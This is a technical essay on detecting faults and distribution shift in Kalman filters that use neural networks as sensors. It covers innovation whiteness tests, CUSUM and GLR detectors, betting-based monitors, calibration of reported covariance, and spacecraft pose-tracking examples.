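Mehra (1970), in *On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering*, gave a correlation test for whether a filter is working optimally and a method for estimating the noise covariances Q and R when the filter fails the test. Zhang, Sidoti and colleagues (2020), in *On the Identification of Noise Covariances and Adaptive Kalman Filtering*, credit him with the first method to estimate them from the innovations of a filter with an arbitrary stable gain. Alspach (1972), in *Comments on 'On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering'*, found that the correlation test needed a modification.

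For the robot, the idea takes three lines. The monitor measures C(0) and C(1), and then

P = C(1) + K C(0)

R = C(0) − P

Q = (2K − K²)P − K²R

In the fog, C(0) = 6 and C(1) = −1 give P = 2, R = 4 and Q = 0.5, which are the true values. Both C(0) and C(1) are needed because different combinations of Q and R can lead to the same gain, as *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (2015) points out.

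For larger systems, the solution for Q and R may not be unique. Zhang and colleagues discuss an example with three state variables and two sensors, where Q and R have nine unknown entries but the correlations give only eight independent equations. If the noises on the three state variables are independent, only six unknowns remain and the solution is unique. Later methods solve for all the entries at once by least squares. *Outlier-robust Autocovariance Least Square Estimation via Iteratively Reweighted Least Square* (2026) adapts this approach to data with outliers, which matters for a network that is occasionally very wrong.

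### Errors that persist from frame to frame

All of these formulas assume that the network's error in one frame is independent of its error in the next. But consecutive frames look alike, so if a reflection on the floor makes the network overestimate the distance in one frame, it will probably do so in the next.

Suppose that the robot enters a corridor where the network's error variance is still 1, but the correlation between the errors at neighbouring frames is 0.9 instead of zero. The estimate soon absorbs part of the error, so the prediction is wrong in the same direction as the next measurement. With e defined as truth minus prediction, this makes the covariance c between e and v negative:

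c = 0.9 × (0.5c − 0.5), so c = −0.82

The prediction's error variance then satisfies 0.75P = 0.25 − 0.5c + 0.5, so P = 1.55. The innovation variance is P + R + 2c = 1.55 + 1 − 1.64 = 0.91, less than half its normal value, but the variance of the updated estimate's error rises from 0.5 to 1.05. A similar calculation gives C(1) = 0.44, so the lag-one correlation is 0.48.

| Condition | Innovation variance | Lag-one correlation | Actual error variance after the update |
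|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sensor variance quadruples | 6 | −0.17 | 1.5 |
| Process variance quadruples | 4 | +0.25 | 1.0 |
| Sensor errors persist | 0.91 | +0.48 | 1.05 |

The filter computes an error variance of 0.5 in every row. The corridor looks like an improvement under an NIS test with only an upper threshold. A two-sided test over twenty steps would often raise an alarm, because the sum now averages 9.1 and the lower threshold is 9.59. But people usually take a low NIS to mean that R is too large, which is badly wrong here. The lag-one correlation is a much better warning, and about 35 measurements are enough to detect it most of the time.

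Retuning the filter with Mehra's equations makes things worse in this case. From C(0) = 0.91 and C(1) = 0.44, the equations give R = 0.018 and Q = 0.66, which would mean that the network is nearly perfect and the world changes slightly faster. A filter retuned to these values has a gain of 0.97, so it nearly copies the network's output. It reports a standard deviation of about 13 centimetres for an estimate whose errors have a standard deviation of about one metre. Its innovations now have almost exactly the expected variance and a lag-one correlation of only 0.01, so both kinds of test pass.

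This is consistent with Anderson and Moore's result that white prediction errors imply an optimal predictor. The retuned filter predicts the network's next output almost optimally, but its distance estimate can still be wrong. Automatic retuning can therefore suppress a correct alarm, and a positive correlation together with an unusually small innovation variance is a good reason not to retune automatically.

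### When the errors are correlated before any shift

A more common problem is that the errors are already correlated over time in normal operation. Gustafsson reports that the errors of his small inertial sensor were independent over time, but this is not true of many sensors. *Adjusting for Autocorrelated Errors in Neural Networks for Time Series* (2021) names two causes of correlated errors: omitted variables and measurements that arrive faster than the noise fluctuates. Both apply to a network that processes ten similar images a second.

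*Towards Consistent Batch State Estimation Using a Time-Correlated Measurement Noise Model* (Yoon and Barfoot, 2023) shows the effect on a real robot with a laser rangefinder, again at ten measurements a second. The robot drove among tubular landmarks for about 12,000 time steps while a motion-capture system recorded its true position. Over windows of eight steps, the errors in the measured landmark positions were clearly correlated, and those in the wheel-based velocity measurements were correlated less strongly.

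For the camera robot, even a moderate correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring network errors produces a lag-one correlation of 0.29 in the innovations. With 400 measurements, the band is ±0.098, so a plain whiteness test would raise an alarm in almost every window. Engineers have three main ways to deal with this.

The filter can model correlated noise by treating the network's error as a second state variable that decays by a known factor at each step. In the corridor example, a filter with the correct factor of 0.9 reduces the actual error variance only from 1.05 to 0.91, because a slowly changing error is hard to distinguish from a slowly changing distance. The larger benefit is that the filter's reported error variance rises from 0.5 to 0.91, matching the actual value. Its innovations are white again, so all the standard tests apply.

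Yoon and Barfoot note that this approach can cause numerical problems, because it leaves no independent noise in the measurement equation. They also describe how Russell and Reale applied it to a deep network that estimates a camera's motion. The alternative is to subtract 0.9 times the previous measurement from the current one, which cancels the persistent part of the error. *Tracking technique for manoeuvring target with correlated measurement noises and unknown parameters* uses a similar reformulation for radars that measure so often that the correlation can't be ignored. Raising R makes the filter less overconfident but does not whiten its innovations.

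All of this requires a good model of the correlation, and the data may not be enough to identify one. Yoon and Barfoot learned theirs from recordings that include the true trajectory, but Seago and Vallado had only the innovations from tracking a real satellite. For one ground station, a drift with a standard deviation of 1 metre and a half-life of 81 minutes seemed just as acceptable as one with a standard deviation of 5 metres and a half-life of 1,440 minutes.

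Learned predictors can capture the correlation without an explicit model of it. In *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026), both noises in a simulated linear system were moving averages over 15 steps. After a short initial period, two learned sequence models predicted the measurements more accurately than a standard Kalman filter, which treated the noises as white. This isn't enough for monitoring, because a model can predict the measurement well while estimating the state poorly, as the corridor example shows.

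**Testing against the nominal autocorrelation.** A monitor can leave the filter alone and ask whether the correlation has changed from its normal value. If neighbouring network errors normally have a correlation of 0.5, the robot's figures become:

| Condition | Innovation variance | Lag-one correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1.56 | 0.29 |
| Sensor variance quadruples | 4.22 | 0.18 |
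| Process variance quadruples | 3.56 | 0.41 |
| Error correlation rises to 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

The correlation is positive throughout, so its sign no longer distinguishes the causes, but the direction of change still does. The correlation falls when the sensor gets worse and rises when the world moves faster. It also rises when the errors become more persistent, but in that case the innovation variance falls.

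The band of ±1.96/√N is no longer valid, because it assumes white innovations. The threshold must be set from nominal windows of the same length, and each window gives only one sample. Recording 99 separate windows of 400 measurements takes 66 minutes. The windows also need to cover the robot's normal range of speeds. When the robot is stationary, the network's errors barely change because the images are nearly identical from step to step, whereas the images change constantly at high speed. Without separate thresholds for different speeds, a long stop could look like a fault.

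Thinning the sequence to every third innovation removes much of the nominal correlation, but also much of the correlation the test is meant to detect. In the original fog example with independent errors, the correlation falls from −0.17 at lag one to −0.04 at lag three. Detecting it with 80 percent probability would then take about 4,500 retained innovations, or more than 22 minutes of driving, compared with 28 seconds for the full sequence. Thinning is useful for calibrating size tests, as Umsonst and colleagues found, but it's a poor choice for a test of correlation.

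Thinning the measurements before they enter the filter has a different drawback, because the filter then updates less often. If errors in consecutive frames have a correlation of 0.9, using every twentieth image reduces the correlation between successive errors to 0.12. But at ten frames per second, a robot moving at one metre per second would then travel two metres between updates.

For a learned sensor, comparing against the nominal autocorrelation is usually the most practical of the three because it needs no true distances and no change to the filter. Modelling the noise is worth the effort when the correlation is stable and the state estimate's reported uncertainty matters for more than detecting shift.

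### Whiteness tests for neural forecasters

When a neural network is the predictor, we can test its residuals for correlation in the same way. Zambon and Alippi (2022), in *AZ-whiteness test*, developed a test for networks that forecast many related time series, such as the readings of traffic sensors along connected roads. It uses only signs. For a single series of residuals, with equal weights, the statistic is

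A = Σ sign(u(t) u(t+1)) / √(N − 1)

Each pair of neighbouring residuals adds 1 to the sum if they share a sign and −1 if they don't. For several sensors, the sum also includes pairs of neighbouring sensors at the same time step. If the residuals are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, A is approximately standard Gaussian. The residuals needn't be Gaussian or even have the same distribution at every step, so the test suits networks whose errors are small on most inputs and large on a few. However, it is less sensitive than the ordinary lag-one test. To detect weak correlation between Gaussian residuals, it needs about two and a half times as many samples.

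Zambon and Alippi first tried the test on simulated data for which they knew the best possible predictor. That predictor passed with a mean absolute error of 0.319, while a simple recurrent network with an error of 0.384 failed. Three graph-based networks with errors between 0.321 and 0.327 passed the combined test for correlation over time and between sensors, although one still showed some correlation over time.

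On real traffic data, by contrast, all four types of network failed the combined test, with p-values below 0.001. The recordings came from 207 sensors in Los Angeles and 325 in the San Francisco Bay Area. With so much data, even a very weak correlation is significant, so a network that fails the test could still forecast well. A plain whiteness alarm would be useless for such networks because it would sound from the first day.

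*Assessment of Spatio-Temporal Predictors in the Presence of Missing and Heterogeneous Data* (Zambon and Alippi, 2023) rescales the statistic to lie between −1 and 1, which makes its size comparable across sensors and periods. In the Los Angeles data, about 8 percent of the readings were missing and had been filled in with the last available value. In two periods with many of these repeated values, the correlation score was high for every forecasting network, while the average forecast error hardly rose.

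They also altered the test data for five sensors by replacing each reading with the average of itself and its two neighbours in time. Those sensors' correlation scores rose clearly, while the forecast error was essentially unchanged. This is their closest experiment to the corridor example, because the data became smoother and a monitor of error size alone would have missed the change.

The scores show where and when the residuals are correlated but not why. The possible causes Zambon and Alippi list are changes in the process itself, faults in data collection and patterns the network never learned. In their solar-energy data, the scores rose every day at dawn and dusk. A runtime monitor with a single threshold for all hours would raise an alarm twice a day unless the threshold were set above those rises.

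## Accumulating evidence over time

A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 measurements an hour, so a test with a false-alarm probability of 1 percent per measurement would raise about 1,080 false alarms an hour. It makes more sense to first decide how many false alarms are tolerable over hours or days of use, and then derive the threshold from that number.

Suppose the robot's operator accepts one false alarm per 100,000 measurements on average, or one in just under three hours. A test on single innovations then needs an NIS threshold of 19.5. In the fog that quadruples the network's error variance, only about 1.1 percent of measurements exceed this threshold, so the alarm takes 93 measurements on average, or more than nine seconds. The test doesn't combine evidence across measurements, so even ten moderately large innovations in a row raise no alarm if each is below the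 threshold.

### The CUSUM test

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which Page published in 1954, keeps a running total g of the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold h:

g(t) = max(0, g(t−1) + s(t))

The increment s is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the new innovation is after the change than before it. The robot's innovations have variance 2 in clear weather and 6 in fog, so

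s(t) = ½ (ν²/2 − ν²/6 − ln 3) = NIS/3 − 0.55

An NIS above 1.65 raises the total g, and a lower value reduces it. On average, s is −0.22 in clear weather and +0.45 in fog, so g stays near zero until the fog arrives and then climbs.

Without the reset at zero, an hour of clear weather would take the total down to about −7,800, and the fog would have to last almost half an hour to cancel that. Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, describes the same problem in a bank of Kalman filters, each built on a different hypothesis about the system. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each hypothesis from its filter's innovations. If a hypothesis is wrong for a long time, its probability becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and it can never recover. Willsky's remedy was to keep every probability above a floor between 0.001 and 0.00001.

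Setting h to ln A gives an average run length of at least A, so the robot needs h = ln 100,000 = 11.5. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves this for a closely related statistic, and also proves that the probability of a false alarm within the first m steps is at most m/A. Both guarantees also hold for the CUSUM, because the related statistic sums the evidence over all possible starting times while the CUSUM takes only the largest term. For the robot, the chance of a false alarm in the first hour is at most 36 percent.

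The second guarantee is useful because the average run length is only a mean, and *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that it permits false alarms bunched at the start. A detector that sounds immediately half the time, and otherwise after 200,000 steps, has an average run length of 100,000 but is useless. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists three common constraints on false alarms: a minimum average run length, a limit on the probability of a false alarm within a set period, and a limit on that probability over the entire stream.

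The log-likelihood ratio requires a guess at what the innovations will look like after the change. Gustafsson gives a version in which this guess is implicit in a constant called the drift. It subtracts the normal mean from the squared residual, divides by the normal variance, and then subtracts the drift. For the robot, the increment is (NIS − 1)/2 minus the drift. With a drift of 0.32 and a threshold of 17.3, this is exactly the fog test above on a different scale, so choosing the drift amounts to choosing which shift to look for. If a thin mist raises the network's error variance by only half, the mean NIS is 1.33 and s averages −0.11. The total then keeps falling back to zero, and an alarm comes only by chance.

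This test also detects only innovations that are larger than expected. If the network keeps outputting the same distance, the innovations shrink towards zero and g stays at zero. A second CUSUM, designed for a variance one third of normal, gains up to 0.55 per frame in that case and raises an alarm after a little over 20 frames.

Errors in the filter's noise settings can also delay detection. In a model of a three-area power grid, *Detecting Cyber Attacks in Power System AGC Using a Drifted Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process* (2026) compared a CUSUM on Kalman residuals with its own maximum-likelihood method. The CUSUM took longer to detect an attack that injected a steadily growing false signal. The paper attributes part of the delay to a mismatched measurement noise covariance, which made the evidence build up more slowly.

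### How long detection takes

The mean detection delay of a CUSUM is approximately

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average value of s when the data come from the changed distribution. It measures how much evidence each measurement contributes. If the innovation variance changes by a factor r and the mean stays at zero,

D = ½ (r − 1 − ln r)

The fog triples the innovation variance, so D is about 0.45 per frame. With an average run length of 100,000 frames, the detection delay is ln(100,000)/0.45, or about 26 frames. That is 2.6 seconds for the robot, compared with more than nine seconds for the single-measurement test at the same false-alarm rate.

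Because of the logarithm, allowing a tenth as many false alarms adds only about five frames to the detection delay. The size of the shift affects the delay far more. If the network's error variance doubles instead of quadrupling, the innovation variance rises by a factor of 1.67, D falls to 0.078, and even a CUSUM designed for that shift takes about 148 frames to detect it.

If the data are independent and both distributions are known, the CUSUM has the smallest worst-case mean delay for a given average run length, a result that *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025) credits to Lorden. *Target Prediction Under Deceptive Switching Strategies via Outlier-Robust Filtering* (2025) uses a similar ratio to detect that a tracked agent has changed its intentions, with an extra term in the denominator for the prior probability of a change.

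The figure of 26 frames does not account for correlation between innovations. This hardly matters in the fog, where neighbouring innovations have a correlation of −1/6. A test that also used this correlation would gain 0.48 per frame instead of 0.45, which saves about two frames. Correlation matters more in normal operation. If the network's errors persist from frame to frame, large innovations come in runs, and the total can reach the threshold far more often than the formula allows. The threshold then has to be set from nominal data, which takes a long time to record because false alarms are rare. At one false alarm per 100,000 frames, recording enough driving to expect ten takes about 28 hours.

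### Estimating when a fault began and how large it is

*A generalized likelihood ratio approach to the detection and estimation of jumps* (Willsky and Jones, 1976) considers sudden changes of unknown size and time, such as a component failure or an abrupt manoeuvre by a tracked vehicle. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test estimates both unknowns from the change's effect on the innovations.

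Suppose something knocks the robot's lens, and from then on the network overestimates every distance by b metres. The first innovation shifts by b. Each update moves the estimate halfway to the measurement, so the second innovation shifts by b/2, the third by b/4, and so on. If an obstacle instead starts moving away at c metres per step, the innovations shift by c, then 1.5c, then 1.75c, approaching 2c. The filter's equations determine the shape of each sequence in advance, so only its size and starting time are unknown.

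Let a(t) be the trace of a fault of size one. For a given starting time, the test computes two sums over the innovations since then:

d = Σ a(t) ν(t) / S

G = Σ a(t)² / S

The best estimate of the fault's size is d/G. The test statistic is d²/G, which is twice the log-likelihood ratio between the best-fitting fault and no fault. *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (2026) uses the same formulas in matrix form to detect changes in a system's parameters.

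For example, with three innovations of 3.6, 2.6 and 0.4 metres, the lens trace gives d = 2.5 and G = 0.66, so the estimated bias is 3.8 metres and the statistic is 9.5. The receding-obstacle trace gives a speed of 1.3 metres per step and a statistic of only 5.3. So the knocked lens is the better explanation, although three measurements are weak evidence for it.

The test repeats this calculation for every possible starting time and keeps the largest value, which *A Review of Changepoint Detection Models* (2019) describes as a double optimisation. The threshold must be higher than for a single known starting time, because the largest of many values is often large by chance. The number of candidates also grows with every measurement, so practical versions search only a window of recent ones, whose length the designer must choose. The search also estimates when the change began, which indicates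 which data the controller should distrust. *A dual-mode generalized likelihood ratio approach to self-reorganizing digital flight control system* applied the test to the F-8 aircraft, where the search for the time of failure was meant to speed up the system's recovery.

The GLR test suits the knocked lens better than unfamiliar images, because a network that receives an unfamiliar image may make errors that match no trace worked out beforehand, and the test will still report whichever candidate fits best. Fog has no such trace because it changes the variance of the innovations and not their mean, but the test can estimate the variance instead. If the n innovations since a candidate starting time have an average NIS of q, the log-likelihood ratio is n(q − 1 − ln q)/2, which is half of Haydon and Brashar's statistic for a single component.

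Evidence of a shift can also fade. The filter absorbs the lens's bias within a few frames, so a 2-metre bias adds at most 2.7 to the expected value of the test statistic, however long the test runs. Slow drift is even harder to detect.

### Several windows at once

Monitors that sum the NIS need no assumed trace. *Kalman Filter-Based Integrity Monitoring Against Sensor Faults*, which covers aircraft on landing approach, updates such a sum by adding each new residual's contribution to the old total. A sum updated this way can be left running indefinitely to collect more evidence.

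Quartararo and Langel (2022), in *Detecting Slowly Accumulating Faults Using a Bank of Cumulative Innovations Monitors*, give a good reason not to. The longer the sum runs, the more sensitive it becomes to errors in the assumed measurement noise. Suppose that the robot's innovations in normal operation have a variance only 5 percent larger than S. A test designed for 1 percent false alarms then has these actual rates:

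| Window (steps) | Duration | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 seconds | 1.6% |
| 2,000 | 3.3 minutes | 22% |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 87% |

This limit on window length is severe for a learned sensor, because few engineers know a neural network's error variance to within 5 percent. Quartararo and Langel therefore use a bank of monitors with finite windows of different lengths. MITRE's patent *Systems and Methods for fault detection in Kalman filter estimation* (2025) covers such a bank. Each monitor accumulates the same statistic over its own window, and the bank raises an alert if any monitor exceeds its own threshold. Short windows detect large faults quickly, while long windows can detect small faults that persist.

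The monitors have to share the false-alarm budget. Giving each of five monitors a fifth of the allowed false alarms keeps the total within budget, however correlated the monitors are. This adds little delay, because detection delay grows only logarithmically as the budget tightens. In the fog example, a budget five times stricter would delay a CUSUM alarm by less than four frames.

### Betting against the nominal distribution

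An average run length of 100,000 still means that a false alarm will come eventually. A test martingale can limit the probability that one ever comes. It tracks the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the data are not nominal. Before each measurement, the gambler chooses how much each possible outcome will multiply the wealth, but the expected multiplier in normal operation can't exceed 1. Ville's inequality, from 1939, shows that if no shift occurs, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs without a shift.

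The likelihood ratio from the CUSUM is such a bet. For the robot, each innovation multiplies the wealth by exp(NIS/3)/√3. An NIS of 0 cuts the wealth to 58 percent of its previous value, and an NIS of 9 multiplies it by 11.6. In clear weather the expected multiplier is exactly 1. The GLR statistic is not a valid bet, because it maximizes the likelihood over the possible faults after the data are in. Averaging the likelihood over the possible faults keeps the bet fair. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Point Detection for Composite Hypothesis in State Space Models* (2019) uses a weighted likelihood of this sort for systems whose F or H matrix changes.

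All of this still relies on S and a Gaussian distribution, which conformal p-values don't require. Each input gets a score for how unusual it is, such as its NIS, and the p-value of a new input is the share of reference scores at least as large as its own. If the new and old scores are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, the p-values behave like independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a classic bet on them, the power martingale, which multiplies the wealth by εp^(ε−1) for some ε between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 1 halves the wealth and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row take the wealth from 1 to 125.

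Video frames violate the exchangeability assumption, so Ville's bound no longer applies. A reflection that produces one p-value of 0.01 will probably produce several in a row, and the wealth can then pass 100 even though the distribution hasn't shifted. Scores based on the innovations of a correct steady-state filter are exchangeable even when the images are not, unless the network's errors persist from frame to frame.

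The strict limit on false alarms also slows detection. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, prove that any detector with such a limit must become slower as the shift comes later, even if it knows both distributions. The delay must grow at least in proportion to ln(t/α)/D, where t is roughly the time of the shift. For fog that arrives after a full day of driving and a limit of 1 percent, this expression gives about 41 frames. The CUSUM needs about 26, but its permitted false alarm rate amounts to roughly nine false alarms during that day. The CUSUM is probably the better choice for a robot with an operator nearby, but not if each alarm grounds a fleet.

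### Two detectors from 2022

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha et al., 2022) applies a test martingale to camera images and avoids the correlation between frames by using only one image per episode, such as one aircraft taxiing down a runway. A neural network receives an image from a new episode and an older one in random order, and guesses which is more recent. Without a shift, it can do no better than chance. The martingale starts at 1, and each correct guess multiplies it by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, so it takes at least 13 episodes to reach an alarm threshold of 100.

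In a flight simulator test where daylight gradually gave way to night, the new method raised an alarm after 14.45 episodes on average, close to the minimum, and missed none of the shifts in 100 trials. A standard conformal martingale took 161.18 episodes and missed 34 shifts, while a version that used features from a pretrained network took 37.44 and missed one. In 300 runs without a shift, the new method raised two false alarms, within its limit of 1 percent.

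Luo and colleagues also tested a robot floating on a nearly frictionless table, which had to dock at a visual target. A network estimated the robot's relative position from images, and a Kalman filter used these estimates as measurements. After each episode, the researchers stuck another white strip over the target. Their monitor raised an alarm at episode 21, and the robot first failed at episode 30. Neither of the older methods raised an alarm before the failure. The monitor used the images rather than the filter's innovations, so the experiment can't show whether an innovation test would have been faster. Because the monitor uses one image per episode, it can guide maintenance and retraining but can't stop a robot in the middle of a run.

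*Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) presents two detectors that work frame by frame. In the main test case, which closely resembles the robot example, one network estimates the distance to the car ahead and another applies the brakes. The first detector uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, which reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly. It reconstructs each frame several times, turns the errors into p-values, bets on them, and feeds the logarithm of the resulting wealth into a CUSUM. The second detector uses a network that maps normal images close to a single point, and bets on the p-values in a sliding window of frames.

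The shift was rain heavier than any in the training data. In one simulated episode, the distance error grew to almost 9 metres and the car crashed. Across the main settings, the detectors raised zero to two false alarms in 108 normal episodes and detected all 92 shifts. Mean detection delays ranged from 12 to 24 frames, or 0.6 to 1.2 seconds.

These delays are impressive, but the false-alarm figures are weaker evidence than they look. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the frames are correlated and the p-values are not independent, so no theorem limits the false-alarm rate. They also searched for detector settings that gave few false alarms and short delays, apparently on the same episodes they used to report the results. Even without that problem, zero false alarms in 108 episodes is compatible with a true rate of almost 3 percent per episode. At about seven seconds per episode, that could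 mean a false alarm every four minutes.

### Betting methods since 2025

Much recent work makes the bets more efficient. *WATCH* (2025) extended conformal martingales to weighted p-values for monitoring deployed AI models. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) notes that any rule that limits the probability of a false alarm can be rewritten as a threshold on a generalised form of the gambler's wealth, so betting loses no generality.

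A standard conformal martingale ranks each new score among all earlier ones, including those from after the shift, so unusual inputs begin to look ordinary. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) bounds this effect by the share of earlier scores that come from shifted data. If the shift comes after 100 frames, that share reaches half after another 100 frames.

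Comparing every score with a fixed reference set solves this. However, Liu and colleagues' baseline, a conditional martingale that makes this comparison, loses wealth on failed bets during normal operation, much like a CUSUM without a reset. In simulations where the scores shifted by one standard deviation, its median delay was 24 steps for an immediate shift and 216 for one after 4,000 normal steps. Liu and colleagues divide the initial wealth among gamblers who start at different times, so some of it is always intact when the shift arrives. Because the shares add up to one, Ville's bound still applies. Giving each new gambler a fresh unit of wealth would guarantee only an average run length.

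The method was also tested on an image classifier, using the uncertainty of the classifier's predictions as the score. When corrupted images followed 8,000 clean ones, the median detection delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the older method. Both methods assume that scores are independent, which is true for shuffled photographs but not for a video stream.

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, bet against a model's prediction of the next step, given everything observed so far, which removes the need to assume exchangeability. This is the recent method closest to an innovation test. It also allows for an imperfect model, because each bet must be fair for every probability in a stated range.

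In an example from Kurečka and colleagues, an agent moves along a line of cells, and the model gives each move a probability between 0.65 and 0.85 of going the intended way. A bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.1 for a successful move and by 0.4 for a slip is fair, since its expected multiplier is at most 0.995. If wind raises the success rate of rightward moves to 0.95, the wealth grows by about 4.5 percent per move and reaches 100 after roughly a hundred moves. They also show that a monitor that reduces every prediction error to a single score can miss a systematic error. Their monitor can use other information, such as the agent's position, and it detected mismatches faster than existing monitors across 23 environments.

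The theory covers only a finite number of possible outcomes. To use it, the robot's monitor would have to sort the innovations into bins and give each bin a range of probabilities wide enough to cover the uncertainty in S. Wider ranges make false alarms less likely when S is slightly wrong, but they also make profitable bets harder to find, so small shifts take longer to detect or go undetected.

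## Checking a neural network that serves as a sensor

Every test based on the NIS needs S, and when a neural network is the sensor, part of S often comes from the network. At each time step the network takes in an image and outputs a measurement z, such as a distance, together with a reported covariance R(t), which states how uncertain that measurement is. The monitor computes the innovation as usual, but uses R(t) in place of a fixed R:

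S(t) = H P(t) H' + R(t)

If the NIS is below the threshold, the filter uses the measurement. Otherwise the gate rejects it, and the filter relies on its prediction until the next image.

S is then no longer a forecast from the model alone, because the network under test supplies part of the yardstick. Suppose that the robot's predicted error variance is 1 and the innovation is 4 metres. With the 1 percent threshold of 6.63, the outcome depends on the variance that the network reports:

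| Reported variance | S | NIS | Decision | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 12.8 | Reject | None |
| 1 | 2 | 8.0 | Reject | None |
| 4 | 5 | 3.2 | Accept | 0.8 m |
| 16 | 17 | 0.9 | Accept | 0.2 m |

A large reported variance gets the measurement past the gate, but it also lowers the gain, so the measurement has little effect. Together, the gate and the gain limit how far any single image can move the estimate. With a threshold h, an accepted innovation is at most √(hS), so with gain P/S the correction is at most P√(h/S). Since S is never smaller than P, the correction can't exceed √(hP), which is 2.6 metres for the robot, whatever variance the network reports. A series of errors in the same direction can still move the estimate further. If the network correctly reports a higher variance in fog, the NIS stays normal and the monitor doesn't detect the fog.

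### Testing the reported covariance

A reported covariance is calibrated if it matches the spread of the network's actual errors. Checking this takes test images with known true values. Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues, in *Identifying Trust Regions of Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe a chi-square test for networks that output a probability distribution instead of a single value. For N test cases, the statistic is

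(1/N) Σ (y − μ)' C⁻¹ (y − μ)

where y is the true value, μ is the network's output and C is its reported covariance. This looks like an average NIS, but it measures the network's errors directly, with no contribution from a filter's prediction. For a single distance and 100 images, the average should lie between 0.74 and 1.30 in 95 percent of cases if the network is calibrated and its errors are Gaussian. With 1,000 images the range narrows to 0.91 to 1.09. A higher average means that the network is biased or reports too little uncertainty, and a lower one means that it reports too much.

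An average over a whole test set can hide errors that cancel. If the network reports twice the true variance in daylight and two thirds of it at dusk, an equal mix gives an average of 1. Walker and colleagues therefore look for regions of the input space that contain enough data, and test the calibration in each. In their demonstrations, which have one input and one output, a region is an interval. For images, engineers would have to define the regions by a property such as lighting or distance, and an unfamiliar image may not belong to any of them.

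Networks can learn to report their uncertainty. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, train a network that locates the corners of a runway and outputs a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. They use the negative log-likelihood as the training loss, which for a Gaussian error e is, apart from a constant,

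e²/(2σ²) + ln σ

A larger σ shrinks the first term and increases the second. The average loss is lowest when σ² equals the mean squared error, so overstating or understating the uncertainty increases the average loss.

They checked the result by comparing the stated probabilities with observed frequencies. For example, 90 percent of the true positions should fall inside the network's 90 percent intervals. They found the reported standard deviations slightly too small and suggest increasing them by about 20 percent for safety-critical use. Chi-square tests are sensitive to even this small correction. If the actual standard deviations are 20 percent larger than reported, the normalised squared errors average 1.44 instead of 1. A test with two degrees of freedom and an intended false-alarm rate of 1 percent then has an actual rate of about 4 percent.

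### Two spacecraft trackers

A spacecraft that repairs a satellite or removes debris has to know where its target is and how the target is turning. Cameras are light, cheap sensors for this task. But real images of a given satellite in orbit are scarce, so engineers train their networks on rendered images, and the first real image is already a distribution shift.

*Adaptive Neural Network-based Unscented Kalman Filter for Robust Pose Tracking* (Park and D'Amico, 2022) combines such a network with an unscented Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear equations by passing a set of sample points through them. The target is a satellite of known shape, called Tango. The network outputs a heatmap for each of several keypoints, which are chosen points on the satellite's surface. The peak of a heatmap gives the keypoint's estimated position in the image, and the filter uses the spread around the peak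 as the covariance of that estimate. A separate branch of the network outputs the satellite's position and orientation directly, without a covariance. The errors of the two branches are only weakly correlated, so the filter uses both.

The gate tests each output separately against the 99 percent chi-square limit. This limit is 9.21 for a keypoint, which has two coordinates, and 11.34 for the directly estimated position and orientation, which have three components each.

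For the branch that reports no covariance, Park and D'Amico computed one from its errors on rendered images and multiplied it by 1,000 for use on real images. The branch's mean position error on rendered images was about 3 centimetres. Multiplying the covariance by 1,000 makes the assumed standard deviation about 32 times larger, so the filter allowed for errors of roughly a metre. The mean error on real images was at most 18 centimetres, so the gate must rarely have rejected a position from this branch.

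The tests used two simulated rendezvous, each lasting two orbits with an image every five seconds. In a laboratory, one robot arm held a camera and another held a half-scale model of Tango, under lamps that imitated light reflected from the Earth. One trajectory was especially hard because the camera did not approach the satellite and saw it from few angles. On this trajectory, the network's mean orientation error, computed from the keypoints, was 2.4° on rendered images and 17.2° on laboratory images. Once the filter had settled, its orientation error on the laboratory images stayed below 2°.

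The distance estimate was less impressive. The abstract gives the position error as less than 10 centimetres, but on the harder trajectory the error along the camera's line of sight averaged 13.4 centimetres in the second orbit. On the other trajectory it averaged 4.9 centimetres. The larger error had a standard deviation of only 0.8 centimetres, so it was almost entirely a steady bias. A gate can't remove such a bias once the filter's predictions include it.

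Park and D'Amico compared the network alone with two versions of the filter, one with fixed process noise and one that retuned the process noise from recent data. Both versions used the gate, so it is unknown how much the gate contributed to the improvement. A motion model and averaging over many images would reduce the errors considerably without any test.

*Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (Francesch Huc and D'Amico, 2026) addresses the harder problem of a satellite whose shape is not known in advance. The system has no predefined keypoints to locate, so it matches surface features between pairs of images. A transformer, a type of network that relates every part of its input to every other part, then estimates how the satellite has rotated and in which direction it has moved relative to the camera.

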